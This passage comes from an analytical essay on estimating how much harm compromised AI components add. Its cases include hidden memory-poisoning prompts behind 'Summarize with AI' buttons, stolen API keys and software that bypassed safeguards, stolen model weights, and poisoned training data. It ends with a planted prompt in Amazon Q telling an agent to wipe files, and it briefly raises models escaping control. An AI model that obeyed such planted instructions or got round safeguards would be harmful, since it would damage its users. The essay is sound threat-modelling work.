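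| Quick search | The component picks out valuable items from data the attacker could already open | How many would the attacker have found in the same time with ordinary search tools? |
| Scale | The attacker makes more attempts or reaches more people | How many could the attacker have managed otherwise with the same money and hours? |
| Control that nobody can revoke | The owner can't end the attacker's use, even after discovering it | How long does that use stay better than what anyone can get lawfully? |

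Quick search matters most to an attacker who is short of time. Suppose an intruder has infected an employee's laptop and can open all 40,000 of the employee's documents, but expects the company to notice within two hours. In that time, keyword search would find 30 of the 100 documents worth stealing, and the employee's hijacked assistant would find 80. The hijack would therefore add 50 documents without granting any new permissions. The comparison is with keyword search because the intruder already has it. Comparing the assistant with opening the files one by one would give a far larger number. An employee who is allowed to use the assistant for such searches gains nothing from the hijack, because the speed is already part of their ordinary access.

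Scale was the largest item in the refund example, but a hijack that reaches many people doesn't always add scale. If an attacker gets an assistant to email a scam to 5,000 of an employee's contacts, the hijack adds borrowed trust, because each email carries the employee's name. The attacker could have sent 5,000 emails without the hijack.

### Planted recommendations and paid advertising

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported on February 10 that companies had hidden a second request behind some of these buttons, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep notes on their user's preferences between conversations, so one click could influence a recommendation weeks later. The visitor asked only for a summary, so this counts as a compromise even though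 they pressed the button.

Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. All 31 were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, gives the number of companies as more than 50, apparently by counting prompts as companies.

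A permission table would show, at most, that a company can now add a line to a stranger's saved notes. Microsoft's severity table would probably leave these buttons unrated, although Microsoft's own security researchers consider them worth hunting for.

Any of the 31 companies could instead have bought advertisements, paid for a sponsored article or worked on their search rankings. Microsoft likens the buttons to the manipulation of search results and to adware, software that keeps showing unwanted advertisements. Some of the sales from a planted recommendation would have happened anyway. The button adds disguise, because the recommendation looks like an impartial answer to the reader's own question, and the reader has no reason to discount it as they could a labeled advertisement. It also adds persistence, since the company doesn't pay again each time the assistant repeats the recommendation.

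Suppose 10,000 people click a button and later ask their assistants about that kind of product. An advertisement shown to the same people would lead 1% of them, or 100, to buy the product, while a planted recommendation would lead 4%, or 400, to buy it. Borrowed trust therefore adds 300 buyers. If each buyer ends up $20 worse off than if they had chosen for themselves, the marginal harm is $6,000. But if only a quarter of the assistants save the instruction, the button produces just 100 buyers, the same as the advertisement.

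That last condition may well hold for some assistants. Microsoft writes that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce earlier behavior in its own Copilot. There is good evidence that companies are trying this, but only weak evidence of how much harm they have done. Microsoft doesn't report how many assistants saved an instruction or how many people bought something because of one. Its most alarming examples are hypothetical, such as a business owner who puts the company's reserves into cryptocurrency on a poisoned assistant's advice.

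Accounting for cost could raise the estimate again. Free tools generate the buttons, so a company that can't afford advertising can still use them. For that company, or for a swindler whose advertisements the big platforms would reject, the baseline may be no message at all. Microsoft also warns that an assistant taught to trust a website may extend that trust to comments that strangers leave there. If so, some of the gain would go to commenters who had nothing to do with the button.

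### What theft added for Storm-2139

The companies could have bought advertising instead. For an attacker, the obvious alternative to stealing access to an AI service is paying for it, and a lawsuit by Microsoft describes in unusual detail what a paying customer gets.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in Virginia in December 2024 over misuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses run OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, who built the tools, providers, who adapted them and sold access, and users. The group had collected publicly exposed customer credentials, and some users made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names four defendants and sets out the company's allegations about how they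 used stolen API keys, the strings of characters that identify a customer's software to the service.

A lawful customer has to meet Microsoft's eligibility criteria, give accurate contact details, accept rules against sexual content and pay for what they use. Microsoft screens requests and results, and looks for patterns of abuse. It can suspend a customer who misuses the service, but typically lets them explain first unless the abuse is severe or recurring. The baseline is therefore that someone determined to break the rules can misuse the service to some extent before being banned.

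| | A paying customer | What theft added |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted images | Available at the customer's own expense | The same images at a victim's expense |
| Name on the account | The customer's | A victim's |
| Prohibited images | Microsoft's safeguards block them unless the customer gets around the safeguards | Little directly, but less risk in repeated attempts |
| After Microsoft notices | Probable suspension | The victim gets a new key, and the thief needs another stolen one |

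The third row involves a separate compromise. According to the complaint, the group also had software that bypassed some of the service's safeguards. A paying customer could probably have used similar software, at least until Microsoft closed the account. An analyst who attributed every prohibited image to the stolen keys would count harm from the bypass as harm from the theft.

The complaint describes seven users and alleges that four made harmful images. The other three got into the service unlawfully but don't appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. They used someone else's identity and had someone else pay, so their marginal harm is essentially what the victims were charged. For the four, we also have to count the harm to the celebrities, minus whatever harm these users would have done without Azure. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models already made such images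 easy to produce, so much of that harm may belong in the baseline. The complaint doesn't address the baseline, and a court doesn't particularly need it to.

Of the six gains, the bill is the easiest to measure, because a provider can add up the charges on each stolen key. The public figures are much less useful. Microsoft alleges that the group obtained at least $1,000 in value over about three weeks and caused losses of more than $5,000 within a year, but these are the minimums the relevant laws require. Microsoft also reproduces a tip sent to its lawyers, according to which one of the group's servers had more than 3,500 users and the possible thefts were in the millions.

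How much stolen keys help a thief avoid bans depends on how many the thief can get. Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024 and says it would have continued beyond September if the company hadn't canceled and replaced the stolen keys. It also expects the group would resume with new ones. The group should be compared with an abuser who opens accounts under false names. If each false account took two weeks to get approved and lasted one week, the abuser could use the service a third of the time. A group with a steady supply of stolen keys could use it all the time, three times as much. A group with only one key might do no better than the abuser with false names.

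### Stolen weights and the lead over open models

Nobody can cancel a copied set of model weights the way a customer can cancel a stolen key. RAND (2024), a US research organization, interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights and concluded that a thief could readily misuse a stolen model without restrictions or monitoring. The thief would need computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which might be possible to infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), against a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. It counted at least one and arguably two leaks of leading models, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

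The $78 million is a tempting measure of what a thief gains, but it is seldom the right one. Most criminals who failed to steal a model wouldn't train their own. They would open an account with an AI company or download an open model:

| | Ordinary account | Stolen weights | Open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The company's best public model | The stolen model, which the company no longer updates | The best open model, usually some months behind |
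| Safeguards | Refusals, filters, monitoring and bans | Refusals that the thief can train away | Refusals that anyone can train away |
| Running cost | The company's price | Hardware | Hardware or a hosting company's price |
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | No | No |

Unlike an account holder, someone who steals a model's weights escapes the developer's safeguards and gains permanent control of the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over who uses the model, and that a developer who releases the weights loses that control for good. Theft has the same effect. But anyone who downloads an open model also escapes those safeguards and gets a permanent copy, so compared with using an open model, theft adds only whatever extra capability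 the stolen model has. In AISI's tests of two open models, safeguards were barely an obstacle. One model occasionally refused a task, and a few repeated attempts got past the refusals.

The marginal harm of theft therefore comes from tasks that the stolen model can do, the best open model can't, and an ordinary account's safeguards would block. If the safeguards are weak, the account becomes a good alternative and theft adds less. Price can also change which alternative is best. AISI calculated that, at list prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, so someone who values many cheap attempts over a few good ones might not need the stronger model.

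As long as the gap lasts, a rough estimate is:

harm added by theft = monthly uplift × (gap in months − age of the model in months when stolen)

Suppose criminals would do $5 million of damage a month with the stolen model, $2 million with the best open model and less with a protected account. The monthly uplift is $3 million. If open models take six months to catch up, stealing the model on the day of its release adds $18 million, and stealing it four months later adds $6 million. If they take three months, the first theft adds $9 million and the second adds nothing, because an open model has already caught up. These are upper estimates, since the monthly uplift shrinks as open models improve during the gap. A thief who takes a model before its release gets a longer lead, which the formula treats as a negative age.

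The result depends heavily on the gap between open and closed models, which several groups have measured as the time open models take to match earlier closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and has a separate one for hacking ability, which Barry describes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 benchmarks and separates those with public data from those with private data.

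| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Scores of leading models | 93 days for the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average since January |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
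| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

About three months is a reasonable starting figure for a general-purpose model stolen in December 2026, but six or seven months is better if the thief wants the model for hacking. The larger gap on private benchmarks favors the longer figures, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen.

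Even when an open model is only months behind the best closed models, attackers can also be able to do much less with it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its US counterpart, compared the open model Kimi K3 with the best closed models. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the comparison is closer to a thief's position than to an account holder's. They gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the attacker's choice, which the best closed models achieved in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best closed models reached 28.5, although Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. A thief who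 needed to run their own code through such browser flaws would have gained a great deal from a closed model.

The gap isn't closing steadily either. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap in general capability of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Mozilla says the gap "resets every release cycle". A stolen model still loses value as open models catch up with it, even if newer closed models keep the overall gap just as wide. RAND notes that guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once its developer publishes the weights, and some companies' rules allow lower security for a model that open ones have matched.

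Under this reasoning, a stolen model gives the thief an advantage only until an equally good one is free to download, even though the thief keeps the copy forever. This assumes developers keep releasing open models. Mozilla reports that the US government considered banning them in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban that worked everywhere would have made the advantage from any earlier theft last much longer.

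Rival developers have a different alternative from other attackers, and the cost of training matters more for them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes in a footnote that weights can reveal some of the methods behind a model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A rival could keep using a stolen method after the model was out of date. Because it is unclear how much weights reveal, and criminals would have little use for the methods, an analyst should list this gain separately from the estimate for criminals.

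### Poisoned models and the people they advise

Unlike theft, poisoning changes a model for everyone who uses it. The attacker's own access may stay the same, so the harm depends on who relies on the model.

Suppose the shop offers each customer a shopping helper that learns from that customer's ratings. A customer who enters nonsense ratings gets bad suggestions, but could have made bad choices without the helper. The marginal harm is zero, which fits Microsoft's "low" rating for such cases.

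Now suppose the shop trains its main agent on product reviews, and a maker of phone chargers submits hundreds of false ones. The agent begins to recommend that maker's charger. If 20,000 customers a month ask the agent about chargers and 2% of them buy this one, it sells 400 a month. But some of those customers would have bought it after reading the false reviews themselves. If that share is 0.5% of the 20,000, then 100 sales belong in the baseline and the poisoning adds 300. If each buyer loses $15, the marginal harm is $4,500 a month until the shop notices.

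Microsoft would rate this poisoning critical even if the agent advised only a dozen people. That may be sensible for deciding which flaws to fix first, but estimating harm requires knowing how many people the agent advises, how many of them follow the advice, and what they lose. A small audience can still lose a lot. In one of Microsoft's hypothetical examples, a planted recommendation leads a single finance chief to sign a contract worth millions.

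The same calculation works for the personal helper, the shared agent, and the "Summarize with AI" buttons, which fall between the two. Each click on a button changes one person's assistant, so the harm grows with the number of clicks, but the person harmed is not the one who planted the instruction. Microsoft's ratings for poisoning cover tampering during training, so they don't apply to an assistant's saved notes.

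### The objection that the list can justify any score

The list of gains leaves room for bias. An analyst can look up a permission but has to judge trust and freedom from bans, and nothing limits the list to six items. Someone could raise the score by adding items such as embarrassment for the owner or damage to public confidence in AI, or lower it by leaving items out or assuming that the attacker had an excellent alternative.

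Each proposed gain should have to meet conditions that some will fail. The analyst has to name the gain, say which attacker received it, estimate its size in units that somebody else could check, and subtract what the same attacker could have got from the best alternative. The three Storm-2139 users who made only permitted images are a good test case. They didn't benefit from anyone's trust in the victims, because no audience took the images for the victims' work. They gained little protection from bans, because Microsoft doesn't suspend customers for permitted images. Their access to the service could be revoked, and the complaint doesn't suggest that they searched anyone's files. Their remaining gains were use of the service at the victims' expense and use of the victims' identities, though the identities were worth little to users with nothing to hide.

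The analyst should count any overlap between gains only once. If a stolen name delays a ban, for example, the extra weeks of misuse belong to both gains. If nobody can estimate a gain, the analyst should list it as unestimated and leave it out of the total, since a guess of zero would be as arbitrary as a guess of a million dollars.

The conditions apply to low scores too. "They could have advertised" justifies a low score when the attacker is a software company with a marketing budget, but not when the attacker is a swindler whom no advertising network would accept. Analysts may still disagree about whether an advertisement would have won 1% or 3% of readers, but they could settle that by running one.

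## Baselines that move: other AI models, competitors and small repeated increases

A trial advertisement would settle the matter only for the month it ran, because an attacker's alternatives change. For attackers who want help from an AI model, those alternatives can change overnight when a company releases a better model.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, by Alaga and Chen (2025), describes the two kinds of baseline AI developers choose between. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they don't consistently specify which kind they use.

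"Pre-AI" is a loose term for baselines set in different years. For one of its weapons thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives, as an example baseline, a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* measures how much a model helps novices with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. An attacker in 2023 could already ask GPT-4 for advice, so a new model would probably show a smaller gain over the 2023 baseline than over the 2021 one on the same task.

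### Five models that each add two points

Suppose an attacker without modern AI has a 10% chance of breaking into a certain kind of company. Developers then release five models, one after another, and each raises that chance by 2 percentage points.

| Best model available | Chance of success | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | | |
| Model 1 | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
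| Model 2 | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Model 3 | 16% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Model 4 | 18% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Model 5 | 20% | 2 points | 10 points |

If attackers make 500 attempts a year, each model adds 10 successful break-ins and all five together add 50. A developer that allows a gain of up to 3 points would approve every model on a post-AI baseline but reject Model 2 on a pre-AI baseline.

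Alaga and Chen warn of this pattern, in which each model looks safe compared with the last one while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls it "risk creep" in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). A lower limit per model doesn't solve the problem, because a developer can release ten models that each add 1 point instead of five that each add 2. A limit on each company doesn't solve it either, because the number of companies can grow.

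*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially. That would happen if the rule allowed each model a proportional increase. For example, if each model may raise the attacker's chance of success by a fifth of its current value, five models take it from 10% to about 25%, and ten take it to about 62%. The same paper accepts that comparing a new model with other available models can help measure what one release adds, but it objects to making the release of an open model depend on a comparison with the developer's previous open model.

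The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a baseline fixed in 2023 doesn't account for this. A fixed baseline can also overstate what a hijack adds. If an attacker hijacks a company's assistant in December 2026 and uses it to write a scam email, a pre-AI baseline would count all of that help as added by the hijack, even though the attacker could have got the same email from many free chatbots.

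For one compromise, the better baseline is therefore the world on the day of the attack, with all its other models, minus the attacker's control over this component. But if the other models are useful only after a jailbreak, the score depends on whether the baseline includes jailbreaking them. Suppose somebody jailbreaks Model 5 and gets the full 20% chance of success. A jailbroken Model 4 would have given them 18%, and an ordinary account with its safeguards intact would have given them 11%. Jailbreaking Model 5 therefore adds 2 percentage points compared with jailbreaking Model 4, and 9 compared with not compromising any model.

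Both figures are correct, but only the 9-point figure measures the jailbreak against ordinary access. An analyst who reports only the 2 points implicitly treats one compromise as normal. The pre-AI figure (10 points here) is also worth recording, because anyone comparing scores from different years will need it to see whether the baseline has moved.

### The argument that another model would have done

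Owners of a compromised component sometimes have a tempting defense: the attacker could have used another model, so this compromise adds nothing. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Another model would have given the attacker equally good help.
2. The attacker would have used it.
3. So the same harm would have happened without this compromise.
4. A compromise adds only the harm that would not have happened without it.
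5. So this compromise added nothing.

It is hard to establish that two models give an attacker equal help, because models with similar scores on general tests can differ greatly on the task the attacker cares about, as Kimi K3 and the best closed models did on flaws in Chrome. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most evaluations still don't measure open models systematically against the alternatives, and that a comparison on release day doesn't settle how much harm an open model could do later. A single comparison doesn't settle this for an agent either, because its owner may connect new tools to it later.

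GovAI gives two reasons why an attacker might not have switched to another model. They may not know that it can help, or they may find it hard to use, particularly if they would have to run an open model themselves. Suppose the compromised model and the alternative would each give a 20% chance of success, but only 60% of attackers know about the alternative and can run it. The others use methods without AI, which work 10% of the time. The baseline is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10%, or 16%, so the compromise adds 4 percentage points even though an equally good model exists.

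Attackers can also use both models. GovAI notes that models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone. If the two models together gave a 26% chance, compromising the second would add 6 percentage points for an attacker who already had the first.

Even after checking all this, an owner may be right that the attacker would have switched without any loss. In that case the compromise added nothing, but the same can be true of every compromise in a group that together does a great deal of harm.

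### Two agents that each add nothing

Suppose the online shop has a second agent, which handles returns, and outsiders can hijack it as easily as the customer-service agent. As before, fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year at a $200 refund and succeed 30% of the time through either agent and 10% of the time by telephone.

| Agents the shop has repaired | Yearly loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | $60,000 |
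| Customer-service agent only | $60,000 |
| Returns agent only | $60,000 |
| Both | $20,000 |

Repairing only one agent saves the shop nothing, because the fraudsters move to the other. Each agent's uplift is therefore zero, yet together the two weaknesses cost the shop $40,000 a year. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that each of two causes is enough to produce the harm on its own.

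Adding the two zeros gives the wrong total. The analyst has to compare the case in which attackers can hijack both agents with the case in which they can hijack neither. If each agent needs its own figure, Shapley values average over the two orders in which the weaknesses can be counted. The first weakness counted gets the full $40,000 and the second gets nothing, so each averages $20,000. This divides the total fairly, but repairing only one agent would not save $20,000.

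The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the moral side of such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference on its own. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In the shop, that group includes the people responsible for the two refund agents, but not those responsible for an agent that only tracks parcels.

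GovAI describes a similar case from the law. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company can say its own precautions would have made no difference. But precautions at any four of the mines would have prevented the disease, so every company belongs to a group that could have prevented it. GovAI says courts in some jurisdictions would hold each company liable, which means abandoning the but-for test.

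Both of Parfit's gunmen fire, whereas each fraudulent refund from the shop goes through only one agent while the other is available but unused. An investigator can see from the payment log which agent the attacker used, but can only predict that the other would have paid instead, and should label that claim as a prediction.

### What to repair and who is answerable

Someone who says that a compromise "added nothing" may mean that repairing the component would waste money, or that its owner isn't to blame. Uplift is good evidence for the first claim but poor evidence for the second.

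Suppose it costs $5,000 to repair the customer-service agent and $8,000 to repair the returns agent. Each repair looks like a waste when assessed alone, but together they cost $13,000 and save $40,000 in the first year. A shop that ranks repairs by uplift alone would put both agents at the bottom of the list and leave them there. It should look for groups of components that can stand in for one another and price the repair of the whole group. Repairing only one agent is the worst choice, because the shop pays for the repair and the other agent's uplift rises from zero to $40,000.

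If the other vulnerable agent belongs to a different shop, the value of a repair depends on whose losses are counted. A repair that sends the fraudsters elsewhere saves the first shop $40,000 but may save the public nothing. The shop's own saving is reason enough for an ordinary business to make the repair. An AI developer is in a different position because most of the harm from a jailbroken model falls on strangers, who gain little from a repair if the attacker just uses another developer's model.

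Blame depends on facts other than uplift, including who controlled the component, what they knew, and what precautions they owed to the people it could affect. Another shop having the same flaw doesn't excuse an owner who knew about it and ignored it for six months. High uplift doesn't prove fault either, because an attacker may find a completely new way to hijack a well-protected agent and steal a great deal through it. In all these cases, the attacker is responsible for the attack.

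### Competitor clauses in companies' safety policies

AI developers have written a version of the "another model" argument into their own rules. Thirteen organizations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and GovAI found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models:

| Company | Date of the version | How other models enter |
|---|---|---|
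| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer's model is as dangerous and lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security for a model that is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security |
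| Meta | February 2025 | A model counts as critical only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It looks for material uplift beyond public research or existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta's test has an overdetermination problem. If two models could each enable the same attack, removing either one would not prevent it, so neither would be critical under the test. GovAI says it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, and a sensible reviewer might well avoid that result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google DeepMind down for a related change, because the September 2025 version of its framework formally allowed it to justify releasing a model by comparison with competitors.

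The companies have a reasonable case. If anyone can download a model that helps attackers just as much, stricter filters on another model will annoy its legitimate users and prevent few attacks, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Anthropic also describes a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for.

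OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 version, sets conditions for adjusting its safeguards in response to another developer. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, which should prevent a direct race to the bottom, provided OpenAI can tell how strong the other developer's safeguards are.

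GovAI doubts that companies can tell. It divides the task into three steps:

1. Establish that the other model has passed the capability threshold. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. Public statements about a rival's model may be incomplete or exaggerated.
2. Establish that the other model lacks equivalent safeguards. Its developer may keep some of them secret, and different techniques can achieve the same result.
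3. Establish that weakening one's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The company has to decide what "meaningfully" means and which safeguards it can relax.

A company that errs at either of the first two steps, by overestimating a rival's model or underestimating the rival's safeguards, will conclude that it can relax its own. Commercial pressure makes both mistakes more tempting. If the owner of a hijacked agent blames "other models", they should have to complete the same steps and also show what this particular attacker would have done, which a forecast about attackers in general can't establish.

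The argument works best for deliberate misuse, where one attacker picks one tool, and badly for accidents. If a second chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, it harms its own users, who weren't using the first. GovAI makes the same point about loss of control. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%, and the two might also make each other more dangerous.

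Even with perfect assessments, the rule itself is flawed because one reckless developer can lower the baseline for everybody, or many small concessions can add up, as in the five-model example. GovAI adds that a company that identifies a risk, installs a safeguard and later removes it because of a competitor may struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

### How the wording has changed since 2025

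Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July no longer has the clause about lowering required safeguards. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it intends to follow regardless of what competitors do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not adopt alone. It promises to assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to admit when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company adds little to the total risk.

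Anthropic still allows itself to argue from marginal risk, but with more disclosure and oversight. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve.

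Competitors can also lead Anthropic to raise its standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every developer with a comparable, highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it commits to matching or exceeding their protection and to delaying its own models until it does. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether these conditions apply.

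In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI favors honesty about constraints over keeping commitments Anthropic wouldn't follow, but worries that other developers will use the policy's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI's wording may change soon. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising its framework after its Astra model neared the threshold for critical cyber capability. OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold. Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April, so the September 2025 wording that GovAI quotes is no longer Google's latest.

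OpenAI also uses different baselines for different decisions. It uses a 2021 baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards against biological misuse, and a comparison with competitors today to decide whether it may relax safeguards. These baselines can be compatible. The fixed date stops a model from looking harmless just because others are dangerous, and the comparison with competitors affects only how the company responds to the danger. A threat modeller can likewise use a fixed baseline to decide which components to examine and a current one to decide which repairs to do first.

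### The case for rejecting marginal risk altogether

Some critics would drop the concept of added risk because they see it as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. They argue that a laboratory that handles viruses carelessly can't defend itself by pointing to another that is equally careless. GovAI makes a milder version of the point, saying it is hard to imagine a regulator letting one airline cut its safety measures because another had killed more passengers. It does find some precedent for the concept in biosecurity, where people may see little added risk in one more laboratory working on a virus that several already study. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, unlike AI developers.

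Critics add that each developer's share of the risk isn't small, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. How far that is true depends on the size of the risk and whether the developers would fail for the same reason. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 2.97%, and the third developer adds almost a third of it. If each has an independent 50% chance, the total is 87.5%, and the third adds only 12.5 points, or a seventh. If all three would fail for the same hidden reason, the third adds nothing. The risk one developer adds is therefore least informative when the danger is greatest or when all developers share the same weakness.

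Defenders of the developers reply that companies don't really rest their case on marginal risk, and that they build powerful models because they expect to improve the outcome, through safety research or by setting an example. That may be an honest account of their motives, but a company that argues from benefits should have to defend those benefits. The reply also doesn't answer the critics' main complaint, which is about what happens when a whole industry adopts the marginal-risk rule.

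The critics seem right that a small marginal figure doesn't excuse anyone and that regulators shouldn't let it replace a limit on the total, but they haven't shown that the subtraction is useless. The shop still needs to know that repairing only one of its two agents will save it nothing, and a rule against marginal reasoning would hide that.

### Baselines in laws and regulations

Some lawmakers and regulators have already chosen a baseline, and their choices give different answers for the same hijacked model.

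California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on advanced AI, excludes some information that models output from its definition of catastrophic risk. The exclusion applies if the public can already get the information in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). The baseline therefore includes books and websites but not rival chatbots. If an attacker jailbreaks a model to get a recipe, the exclusion doesn't apply merely because the attacker could have got it from another jailbroken model.

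The exclusion covers information only. If a hijacked agent carries out an attack by itself, a manual describing the attack doesn't put that harm in the baseline. The law also concerns far larger losses than most hijacks cause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with the law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. A threat modeller at the shop can use the same distinction between public information and rival models, but would have to apply it to smaller losses.

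According to GovAI, the security commitment in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies assess risk relative to open models. That fits the earlier estimate for stolen weights. GovAI finds it less clear whether the same comparison is allowed for safety measures, such as those that stop a model from helping with an attack. On this reading, an analyst can cite the Code to support a low score for a stolen model that open models have overtaken, but not for a jailbreak.

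European rail and other transport regulation includes a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". As GovAI explains it, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A competitor clause also compares a system with what already exists, but it can let a company become as lax as somebody else, which GAMAB would forbid if that meant falling below the current standard. GAMAB would have stopped the first of the five models, because 12% is more than 10%.

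The shop's existing system is its telephone staff, who pay 10% of false claims and lose $20,000 a year. An agent that pays 30% under attack fails the test. An agent that pays only 8% also fails if scripts let fraudsters make 5,000 attempts instead of 1,000, because the yearly loss is then $80,000.

Other industries use ceilings that don't depend on any existing system. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* cites a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI risks are much harder to estimate than engine failures, so nobody can yet apply such precise limits to a jailbreak. Refund fraud is easier to count. If the shop set a ceiling of $25,000 a year, its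 $60,000 loss would exceed it even though each of its two agents, scored separately, adds nothing.

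## Incident reports that credited the AI component with too much

A shop can look up its own refund losses, but anyone scoring a hijack elsewhere has to rely on published reports. The first reports usually appear within days and often describe what the AI did in more detail than what the attacker could already do. In several well-known cases from 2025 and one from 2026, later or more careful accounts attributed much less of the harm to the AI component.

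### Amazon Q and the wiping instruction

Amazon Q is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services that programmers can add as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. On July 23, 2025, 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that a hacker had planted an instruction in the extension telling an AI agent to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. Amazon had then released the altered version to the public. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times.

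The hacker could already publish code in the extension, which gave them far more power than the planted instruction did. According to Visual Studio Code's *Extension runtime security*, an extension has the same permissions as the program itself, so it can read and write files, contact other computers and run other programs. Anyone who can publish code in an extension can therefore delete a user's files with a few ordinary commands. The planted instruction could delete them only if the user also had the separate Amazon Q command-line tool and the model followed the instruction. For an attacker who wanted to destroy files, the AI step added no permissions and was probably less reliable than ordinary code, so its uplift was about zero.

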